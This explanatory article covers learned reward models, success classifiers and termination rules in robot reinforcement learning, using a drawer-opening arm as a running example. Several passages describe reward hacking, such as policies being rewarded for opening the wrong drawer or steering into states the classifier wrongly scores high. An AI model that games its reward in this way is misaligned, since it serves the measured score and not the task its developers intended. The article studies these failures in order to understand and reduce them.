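# Learned reward models and termination classifiers in reinforcement learning

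## What are learned reward models and termination classifiers?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned higher rewards. A learned reward model is a trained model that supplies the rewards. A termination classifier is a trained model whose output ends an attempt when the task looks finished or the attempt looks unrecoverable. A learned evaluator is any trained model that does either job or both. Evaluators learn their standards from reference data, which can be demonstrations, examples of success, labels, or comparisons between attempts. This data is always incomplete and partly wrong, but training still pushes the agent towards high scores, whether or not its behaviour deserves them.

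### A robot arm and a drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed a robot arm in front of a cabinet to "open the middle drawer", first in a simulator and then with a physical arm. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further and the middle drawer ends up less than 54 mm open, the attempt is a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot performed the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

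The state is the full situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints and how far each drawer is open. The robot can't observe most of this directly and works from camera images and readings of its own joints. An action is a command to the motors. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into the next action. An episode is one attempt, from the reset that puts everything back in place until something ends it. In the drawer task, an episode lasts 300 control steps and the policy picks a new short movement every four steps, so it makes 75 decisions. A rollout is one attempt by the current policy, recorded as a trajectory of states and actions.

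Rewards may arrive along the way or only at the end, and training aims at their discounted sum, the return. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm earns a single reward of 1 at its 75th and last decision. The discounted value of that reward at the first decision is 0.93 with γ = 0.999, which Luo and colleagues used, and 0.48 with γ = 0.99.

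The value function V(s) estimates the return from state s onwards if the agent keeps to its current policy. It should be high when the gripper is holding the right handle and low when the arm is jammed against the cabinet frame. The learning algorithm has to estimate these values, usually with a second neural network. Many papers call that network a critic, but some use the same word for a reward model, as *CriticHack* does. A reward model scores what the robot has done, while a value function predicts all the reward still to come, so errors in the reward model carry over to the value function.

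### Why learn the reward at all?

A robot arm learning to open a drawer in a simulator doesn't need a learned reward model, because the simulator records exactly how far the drawer is open. One line of code can set the reward to that distance divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. Luo and colleagues used rewards of this sort as a control. On a real cabinet, the distance has to be measured or estimated, and a camera provides only pixels.

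One solution is to attach sensors. In a door-opening task described in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), researchers used an inertial measurement unit, a small motion sensor, to measure the angles of the door and its handle. Another solution is to build a vision system that finds the objects, or to write task-specific tricks for detecting success from the image. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls many of these solutions manual and tedious. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that learning straight from images is appealing because engineers can skip the separate vision system, but a hand-written reward makes them build one anyway to tell whether the task is done.

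A rule written for opening a drawer doesn't help with folding a towel. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that address this problem with a shared evaluator, a single model that takes a video and an instruction and returns a score for whatever task the instruction names. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on real robots has typically relied on people scoring attempts by hand or on brittle formulas that engineers tune by trial and error.

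A language model can write the reward code instead, which saves the engineer time but doesn't remove the need for sensors, because the code can only use measured variables. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these variables are often noisy, partial or missing outside simulators and instrumented rooms.

Hand-written rewards can also be wrong. The 54 mm rule gives full reward when the arm opens the middle drawer and drags the upper one out with it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, states that every source of reward can leave out a condition that matters or introduce an error that the agent can exploit.

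### Stopping rules, written and learned

Engineers write stopping rules by hand too. *InterMimicGen* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) trains a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements with objects, such as moving a box. The code ends an attempt if the humanoid falls, or if either its body (excluding the hands) or the object strays more than half a metre from the reference motion. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) applies similar limits to simulated rats and insects. The reasoning goes back at least to *DeepMimic* (2018). A character that has fallen may find it hard to resume its motion, so without a cut-off, the early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground.

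The half-metre rule requires a reference position for every moment and exact coordinates to compare with it. A robot that views a drawer through a camera has neither, but it can use a learned rule, which requires only examples. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) is an early case. According to *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), the 2019 method ends episodes based on the predictions of a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell reference behaviour from the agent's own.

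With a discriminator, nobody has to choose a distance, because training sets the limit using whatever features happened to separate the two sets of examples. This is useful, but it also makes the discriminator's behaviour harder to predict. An engineer can work out when the half-metre rule will fire by reading it, but mostly has to run a discriminator to see what it does.

### Termination and truncation

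An episode can end in two ways that look identical on video and differ by one term in an equation. Many algorithms learn the value function through small corrections. After a step from state s to a new state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a target y and moves V(s) a little towards it. While the episode continues, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. Pardo and colleagues set out what should happen at the end:

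- termination: y = r
- truncation: y = r + γV(s′)

The algorithm counts all future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it still estimates the reward that would have followed if the episode had continued.

Suppose the middle drawer is 40 mm open and the arm is pulling steadily. No reward has arrived yet, γ is 0.99 and V(s′) is 0.9. If the episode is truncated there, the target is 0.89 and the pull appears valuable, but if the episode terminates there, the target is 0 and the same pull appears worthless.

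Theorists represent termination with an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters at the end and never leaves. By the usual convention, every reward there is zero. Programmers implement termination with a flag. *ReBound* (2026), on reinforcement learning for driving, describes the common version, in which a flag c is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The term for future rewards is multiplied by 1 − c, so after a crash only the immediate reward r remains.

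The usual guidance comes from *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning. Termination depends on the state, while truncation depends on elapsed time. Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing by driving in a way that would crash the car just past the line. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, slightly slower and much more safely. The difference can be large in practice. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of 200 steps, treated the time limit as a truncation, and got a policy that could keep hopping for at least a million steps.

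Gymnasium reports the two endings with separate flags. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the flags as part of the standard interface, and *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast GPU routines for reinforcement learning, follows the same two rules.

This guidance fits a learned classifier badly. The classifier's output depends on the state, as a termination should, but the arm and the drawer are still there after the stop, and the attempt could continue. It is safer to classify the stop by the update target. The stop is a termination if the code sets the future value to zero, and a truncation if the code keeps γV(s′). This choice also changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

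### Thresholds and errors

A classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a detection. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate both progress and the probability of success from a robot's video and an instruction. In its reinforcement learning recipe, the episode ends as a success once that probability passes 0.6.

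Luo and colleagues checked this test on 4,464 drawer attempts from five training runs with Robometer. It fired on 73% of the real successes. The other 27% were false negatives of success detection, in which the drawer was open but the test did not fire. It also fired on 89% of the wrong-object failures and 2% of the other failures, which were false positives. Overall, about two in five of the attempts it would have ended as successes were failures. A policy that behaved differently would produce different rates.

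Raising the threshold for success normally lets through fewer failures but misses more successes. In this sample, raising it would not have helped much, because the wrong-object failures tended to score above the real successes, so a higher threshold would tend to reject the successes first. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the wrong drawer still ranked above the right one.

For a failure detector, the consequences of false positives and false negatives are swapped. A false positive flags a good attempt as a failure, and if the alarm ends episodes, it stops an arm that was about to open the drawer. A false negative lets a doomed attempt continue. Liang, Lin and colleagues describe one such detector, SAFE, which computes a running failure score from the internal features of the robot's own policy. It raises an alarm when the score first crosses a threshold that its designers calibrate on successful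 attempts. "False positive" can therefore mean a rewarded failure or an interrupted success, depending on whether the detector looks for success or failure.

### Three jobs, often one model

An evaluator can give reward, end an episode as a success, or end it as hopeless or implausible (the behaviour no longer resembles the reference data). A score used as reward has to be accurate in every state the policy can reach, because training pushes the policy towards states with high scores. A success detector only has to identify the moment an attempt succeeds. A detector of hopeless attempts has to predict failure, and ending the episode prevents anyone from checking whether the prediction was right.

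One model often does several of these jobs. *WEVO* (2026), which trains robot policies on video from a generative model of the world, uses a single estimate of task progress. Increases in the estimate are the reward, and the episode ends as a success once the estimate has stayed at 0.9 or above for five readings in a row. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a success classifier provides the reward at every step of an imagined rollout and ends the rollout when its confidence exceeds 0.90, partly so that the agent cannot keep collecting reward after the task is done. In Robometer's recipe, the reward at each step is the estimated progress (between 0 and 1) minus one, and the episode ends when the success test detects that the task is done.

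Using one model for both reward and termination saves work, but a single error can then affect both. When the arm pulls the upper drawer and Robometer wrongly scores that as success, the attempt earns reward for progress and then ends early, avoiding the penalty for the remaining steps. In the sample that Luo and colleagues examined, the success test fired at step 236 on average for wrong-object failures and at step 295 for real successes. When they compared a random success with a random wrong-object failure, Robometer's success probability alone ranked the success higher about 20% of the time, and the full recipe did so about 13% of the time. Some of that drop may come from the progress rewards rather than the early stop, since the comparison changes both.

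Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had run into the same problem on a physical robot with a competing reward model, RoboReward. It frequently gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because the same scores were also used to detect success, the robot reset too soon and training reinforced the wrong behaviour. The success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, which later gave reward for the wrong drawer.

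Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. For example, a robot arm might learn to open the upper drawer because its evaluator mistakenly rewards this. Reward hacking does not require an intention to cheat, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well.

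## How is a reward learned from demonstrations, success examples and comparisons?

The errors that a policy can exploit depend largely on how its evaluator was trained. An engineer who wants a robot arm to open the middle drawer could record a person steering the arm through the whole movement, photograph the open drawer, or show someone two attempts and ask which went better. Each kind of data calls for a different loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and leads to a different formula for the reward.

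### Demonstrations

Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations to train a policy without any reward. The policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Errors compound, because a small one can take the arm into a state the demonstrator never visited, where the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, GAIL, that gets a reward from a discriminator instead. The discriminator D takes a state s and an action a and estimates the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations rather than from the policy's own rollouts. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question:

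L(D) = −E_demo[log D(s, a)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

E_demo is the average over the demonstrations, E_policy the average over the rollouts, and the logarithms are natural. The loss is low when D is near 1 on demonstrations and near 0 on rollouts. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses this convention. Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the pair came from the policy, so D and 1 − D swap places in their formulas.

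Training alternates between the two networks. Each round starts with new rollouts from the current policy. The discriminator takes a step towards separating these rollouts from the demonstrations, and then the policy takes a step towards behaviour that the discriminator scores as a demonstration.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator has a simple form, which *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives as:

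D*(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

Here d_E is how often the pair occurs in the demonstrator's behaviour and d_π is how often it occurs in the policy's. If the demonstrator pulls steadily on the middle handle nine times as often as the policy does, D* for that pull is 0.9. Once the policy does it just as often, D* is 0.5. Ho and Ermon showed that the best discriminator's loss measures the distance between the two distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant). The loss is highest when the distributions are the same, so a policy that maximises it matches the demonstrator.

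Researchers turn D into a reward in three common ways:

| Reward | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with D, but their signs affect whether longer or shorter episodes earn more. Orsini and colleagues compared them in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. The last formula, the sum of the other two, did best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, while −log(1 − D) did best with human demonstrations. Only two of the ten tasks used human data, so the second finding is weaker, but it suggests that testing imitation methods only on demonstrations from trained agents may be misleading.

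In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward. On the harder simulated tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, and with a simulated humanoid it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size they tried. Behavioural cloning never got above 60% on the humanoid. However, GAIL needed about as many interactions with the simulator as the demonstrators had needed during their training.

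GAIL treats everything in the demonstrations as worth copying. If the person steering the arm always paused before grasping the handle, pausing raises D, and the loss does not treat the pause as less important than opening the drawer. The reward also depends on the current policy. With −log(1 − D), the steady pull on the handle gets a reward of 2.30 while it is rare in the rollouts and 0.69 once the policy has mastered it, although the drawer opens just as far. For the same reason, a discriminator saved at the end of successful training would give a new policy little guidance.

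### Examples of success

Photographs of the open drawer are much easier to collect than demonstrations, and they leave the robot free to find its own way of opening it. Singh and colleagues describe the basic recipe. The user supplies states with labels for success and failure, a classifier learns to estimate the probability of success, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

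The reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success, so it is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the reward, as does raising it from 10% to 100%. In practice, the reward often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before it has ever succeeded.

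The classifier's training data don't cover most of the states a robot can reach. For example, every failure in the training set might show a closed drawer with the arm off to one side. An image in which the gripper hides the front of the cabinet resembles neither the successes nor the failures, but the network still outputs a score for it, which may be high. If the arm happens to reach that position and gets a high score, training makes it go there more often. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training physical robots, call these states "adversarial". According to Singh and colleagues, how much the robot exploits the classifier depends strongly on the failures in the training set. They say the user can rule out exploitation only by covering the whole state space, but this is impossible with camera images.

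*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which starts with only success examples and uses states from the policy's own rollouts as failures. In each round, the policy makes rollouts, the classifier trains to separate the success examples from the states in those rollouts, and the policy trains on the new reward. When the arm gets a high score by hiding the cabinet, those images are added to the failures and their score falls. GAIL uses the same loop, but with demonstrations instead of examples of successful outcomes.

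In the original version the discriminator has a fixed structure:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s))

In D = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s)), only p_θ is learned, because π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to action a in state s. The reward log D − log(1 − D) simplifies to log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s), a learned score plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes. SERL uses the simpler reward log p(success | s) and retrains the classifier after each iteration.

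Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. When a simulated four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 m away, it ended an average of 2.71 from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 with VICE. When an arm had to push an object to a target, the final distance was 0.25 with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. VICE also did better on these two tasks than a reward of 1 for actually being in the goal region and 0 elsewhere, probably because its score also guided learning further from the goal. There were only five runs per task, and the ant's results varied a lot between runs.

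VICE has a drawback that grows as the policy improves. Once the arm starts opening the middle drawer, images of the open drawer are added to the training set labelled as failures. An ideal classifier would still score success higher, because it would give 0.5 to a state that was equally common among the examples and the rollouts, and close to 0 to a state that never appeared among the examples. But a real classifier is trained on a limited number of photographs, and it can lower its loss by using details such as the lighting or where the arm was resting to tell them from rollout images. It may then score a real success no higher than a failure.

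The discriminator in GAIL has the same problem, and *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* measured how much it harms learning. The "false negatives" are successful rollouts labelled as failures in the discriminator's training data. The agents had to follow instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in a small grid world, and ordinary GAIL failed on all four levels. When the researchers used the simulator's true reward only to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's failures, the agents learned with at least ten times less data.

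On a real robot, there is no simulator to check which rollouts succeeded. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the rollouts as an unlabelled mixture that may include successes. *Combating False Negatives* instead creates examples of failure by pairing rollouts with different instructions. For example, a rollout that reached the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball". This removes most of the wrong labels, but the discriminator no longer trains on the agent's behaviour under its original instructions, and the agent can exploit the resulting errors. The researchers added more discriminators to limit this.

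VICE's trade may still be worth accepting. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) argues that rewarding a failure hurts learning far more than failing to reward a success, and tests this by randomly flipping correct rewards in either direction. An agent that misses some rewards at random can still collect the others. But VICE's errors are more harmful than random flips because they occur on whatever the policy has just learned to do well.

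The classifier can also become too good at its job. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, point out that early in training the policy's states look nothing like the success examples, so a classifier can separate them perfectly with a boundary almost anywhere and give every state the policy visits a probability near 0. The policy then has nothing to climb. Their remedy is to fit the classifier twice for each state s, once with s added to the data as a success and once with s added as a failure, and to compare how well each fit accommodates the label it was given:

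r(s) = p₁(success | s) / (p₁(success | s) + p₀(failure | s))

If the classifier kept a separate estimate for every state, a state outside the success examples would get a reward of 1/(N + 2) after the policy had visited it N times. This reward falls from 0.5 before the first visit to 0.1 after eight, which encourages the policy to try unfamiliar states.

Singh and colleagues had a person correct the labels. At regular intervals, the robot shows the user the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last question, and the user says whether it is a success. This worked better than asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, because a policy exploits states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, and those states have high scores. The robots learned to shelve books, drape cloth and push a mug onto a coaster with 25 to 75 questions per run, while VICE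 had typically used around 50,000 success images.

### Comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks one, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discard pairs the person could not compare.

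The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns these choices into a reward. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. For clips, the strength is the exponential of the total predicted reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) sets out the standard version. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, then:

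P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

L = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

The label y is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second.

Suppose the arm pulls the middle drawer in one clip and bumps the cabinet frame in the other. The reward model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for three steps of the pull, a total of 2.0. For the bump, it predicts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers the pull is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. If they prefer the pull, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If they prefer the bump, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

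The predicted probability that one clip is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their total predicted rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 10 to the predicted reward of every step doesn't change that probability, so these comparisons can't determine whether rewards should be positive or negative. Designers have to choose the sign separately, and it matters when episodes can end at different times.

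The formula also makes assumptions about people. It adds up rewards without discounting, which assumes that the person doesn't care when something happens within a clip. It also treats disagreement with the true reward as random noise that is most common when two clips have similar total rewards. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, points out that the formula ignores systematic bias. If people consistently favoured clips in which the upper drawer moved, say because it was nearer the camera, the reward model would learn that as a genuine preference. Singh and colleagues add the practical objection that early in training all the attempts may be equally bad, which gives people little reason to prefer one over another.

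Developers of language models use the same loss with written answers in place of clips. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, each training example contains a chosen and a rejected answer, normally to the same prompt. The reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer and gives a single score, and its loss is:

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

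The developers then train the language model to write answers with higher scores. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the reward model's loss. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

### Reward models for many robot tasks

The methods above usually produce an evaluator for one task. Evaluators shared across tasks, such as Robometer and RoboReward, start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text.

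Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer on the sum of three losses. The progress loss uses successful demonstrations. Its target for frame t of a video with T frames is t/T, so the third of eight frames has a target of 0.375. The model predicts a distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the mean is its progress estimate. The success loss has a target of 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others. Some operators had kept recording after finishing the task, so the researchers checked ten recordings from each data source to see where the task ended. For the preference loss, the model predicts which of two videos better follows the instruction.

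Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this last loss does not directly train the progress score that later serves as a reward. The choice comes from a separate output computed from both videos, so the loss affects the progress score only through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

The training set, RBM-1M, contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated attempts. Many real failures have no progress labels, because progress is hard to judge at each moment of a failed attempt. The preference loss can still use these failures if each is paired with an attempt that succeeded on the same instruction. The researchers also made failures from successful videos, either by playing part of a video backwards with falling progress targets, or by pairing a video with the instruction for a different task and setting its progress to 0 throughout.

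Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward for a simpler task. It takes a whole attempt as input and gives the final state a single grade from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose grades after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with a learned progress score did almost as well as those trained with the true reward, but policies trained with a learned success-or-failure label did much worse. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can apply them more consistently.

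Most of RoboReward's source videos were successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures from them. They used language models to write new instructions that a given video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also created failures by cutting videos short. A vision-language model checked the results. The final training set had 45,072 graded examples, including real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people had scored.

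Lee and colleagues then trained their smaller model with and without the manufactured failures. Its average error across the benchmark was 1.45 grades without them and 0.85 with them. On the RoboArena trials, where the failures are real, the error was almost the same (0.80 without and 0.81 with). The failures in the rest of the benchmark were manufactured by the same process, although people checked every example, so the improvement there may partly reflect training on the same kind of failure. The model trained without manufactured failures was also trained only on top-graded videos from those sources.

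Liang, Lin and colleagues explain in their survey what these labels miss. A target of t/T assumes that progress increases with time, which is reasonable for a smooth demonstration but not for an arm that stalls or drops something. Reversed video teaches the model that running backwards is bad, but real failures, such as an arm losing its grip on an object, happen while time runs forwards. Pairing a video with another task's instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but in many real failures the arm does the right task and gets one detail wrong. For example, the arm's evaluator needs to distinguish opening the upper drawer from opening the middle one, but random swaps would seldom pair a video of the upper drawer opening with the instruction to open the middle one.

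### What the number means

Engineers call the output of all these evaluators a reward, but the numbers represent different things. Liang, Lin and colleagues sort the methods in their survey into five families by what a model's direct output represents. The table applies these families to an example in which the arm is still pulling a middle drawer that is 27 mm open, halfway to the 54 mm that counts as success.

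| Family | Question | Possible output for the half-open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | A probability near 0 that the task is done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 0.5 |
| Relative | Which is better? | Better than an attempt that has reached 10 mm |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how much time or reward is still to come? | 20 steps left, or an expected return of 0.9 |
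| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Separate numbers for success, progress and preference |

RoboReward belongs to the outcome family, because it grades how an attempt ended. Robometer is a hybrid. The survey covers only models built on CLIP, an image-and-text model, or on later foundation models, so it excludes the original GAIL and VICE. VICE's classifier would fit the outcome family, since it detects success. GAIL's discriminator fits none of the five families very well, because it estimates whether behaviour looks more like the demonstrator's than the current policy's.

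Suppose the arm opens the drawer fully but then loses its grip, and the drawer slides halfway shut. An accurate outcome score falls to nearly 0, and an accurate progress score falls to 0.5. The expected return may barely change if the policy usually recovers from slips, but it would drop sharply for a policy that rarely does. A model that learned progress from elapsed time might keep raising its score while the drawer closes. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators and found that step-by-step scores generally tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task.

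## What does imperfect reference data do to the evaluator?

Training labels that rise with time probably partly explain why step-by-step scores track elapsed time. Other flaws in the reference data can make an evaluator respond to the lighting in a room, reward a demonstrator's fumbles, score real successes too low or favour physically impossible movements.

### Irrelevant differences

Suppose a person records demonstrations of opening the drawer in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. At first, the discriminator can tell demonstrations from rollouts either by the light or by whether the drawer opens. As the arm improves, more of its rollouts end with an open drawer, but the difference in light remains. Separating the two sets still lowers the discriminator's loss, so training makes it depend more on the light. Eventually it may give every rollout a D near 0, and then the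 reward −log(1 − D) is near 0 whether or not the arm opens the drawer.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyses this problem and proposes a remedy, TRAIL. The researchers tested the extreme case on simulated robot arms by giving every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. The agents could still learn something, because their training data included the demonstrations. They earned about half as much reward as TRAIL at lifting a block, but made no progress when there were two extra blocks on the table.

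TRAIL uses two "constraining sets" of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the rollouts, chosen so that only irrelevant details distinguish them. The researchers normally took the first ten frames of each episode, before the person or the robot had done anything useful. Images of an arm moving at random in both settings worked about as well. The discriminator's loss becomes:

L_TRAIL = L(demonstrations, rollouts) − c · L(early demonstration frames, early rollout frames)

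L is GAIL's cross-entropy loss. The switch c is 1 while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the early frames, so the discriminator unlearns the details it used to classify them. The switch matters because a discriminator that misclassified every early frame would still be using the irrelevant details, but with the labels reversed.

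In one test, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations and the rollouts. The researchers compared TRAIL with a version of GAIL that also ended successful attempts early, so the main difference between the two was TRAIL's constraining sets. The colour mismatch made GAIL worse at lifting a block, while TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators.

The extra blocks caused more trouble, although the robot's appearance had not changed. Adding them lowered GAIL's reward from about 165 to about 30, out of a maximum of 200, while TRAIL's rose from about 155 to about 180. GAIL's discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new demonstrations of the same task below 0.5, as if they came from the agent. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the rollouts from the demonstrators' block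 positions.

General methods for preventing memorisation can't fully solve this, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the right one has left the table. TRAIL still needed one such method, random changes to the images' brightness, cropping and so on. Without it, TRAIL's reward with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

The early frames also show only differences that exist from the start. If the demonstrator always waved the arm to one side after opening the drawer, the first ten frames would not include the wave. An engineer could build other constraining sets, but would first have to know that the wave was irrelevant.

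### Demonstrations of mixed quality

Even a discriminator that ignored every irrelevant detail would still reward the demonstrators' mistakes. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, proposed asking people to score the demonstrations. Scoring can be easier than demonstrating. For example, a basketball fan can often recognise a good move without being able to make it.

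The confidence score r(x) is the probability that a state-action pair x came from an optimal policy rather than a worse one. If p(x) is how often the pair occurs in the mixed data and α is the share of the data that came from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule gives:

p_optimal(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

Each demonstrated pair therefore gets a weight of r(x)/α in the discriminator's loss:

L(D) = −E_demo[(r(x)/α) log D(x)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(x))]

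If a third of the data is optimal, a steady pull on the handle with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and a fumble with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3. The average score is the estimate of α.

Wu and colleagues assumed that only some of the data would have scores, and used 20% in their experiments. One of their methods trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then applies the weights. Their other method, IC-GAIL, leaves the demonstrations unchanged and adds poor behaviour to the agent's side of the comparison, so the two sides match only if the agent supplies the good behaviour. This avoids relying on a separate classifier that may be wrong, but it learned more slowly. On simulated movement tasks in which about a third of the data was optimal, both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin, though the gain was smaller for a two-legged walker.

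Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong scores by adding Gaussian noise to them on a task with a simulated ant, and both methods still performed well. This is a mild test because the noise was as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so many of the errors would cancel out, and because the scores came from a classifier rather than from people. A person's errors may all be in the same direction. If someone consistently gave 0.9 to pulls on the upper drawer, those pulls would also get a weight of 2.7, the discriminator would learn to reward them as expert behaviour, and nothing else in the loss would correct this.

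Later work has tried to do without the scores. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists methods that take their weights from a discriminator, and others that treat the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that some demonstrators are better than others. If one person acts well 90% of the time and another only 10%, an action that appears mostly in the first person's recordings is probably good.

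Their method starts with random guesses about each demonstrator's skill. It trains a model to predict who produced each state-action pair, and uses its predictions to calculate the probability that the pair is good. It then re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats. The researchers can't tell from the recordings alone which of the two groups of behaviour is good, so they check five pairs with an expert and swap all the labels if most are wrong. Checking one pair worked about as well.

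With six demonstrators who acted well between 10% and 90% of the time, the method earned an average reward of 6,085 on the ant task. GAIL earned 1,387 on the same data and 5,660 when given only the good pairs. The method had more trouble when every demonstrator was poor, acting well only 5% to 15% of the time. Across four tasks, only 43% to 79% of the pairs the initial model labelled good were actually good. Further training alongside the agent raised this to between 88% and almost 100%.

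However, the experiment suited the method. All six sets of demonstrations mixed the same two policies, one good and one poor, as the theory assumes. The researchers also used the true average share of good pairs to decide how many to keep. Real demonstrators have different styles and make different mistakes, and nobody knows the true share of good pairs in their data.

A skilled demonstration can still be useless to a robot whose body can't perform it. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) gives such demonstrations less influence, again without confidence scores.

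If a reliable task reward is available, the demonstrations can serve as advice instead. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, trained a function Φ that is higher for behaviour resembling the demonstrations, and changed the reward to:

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

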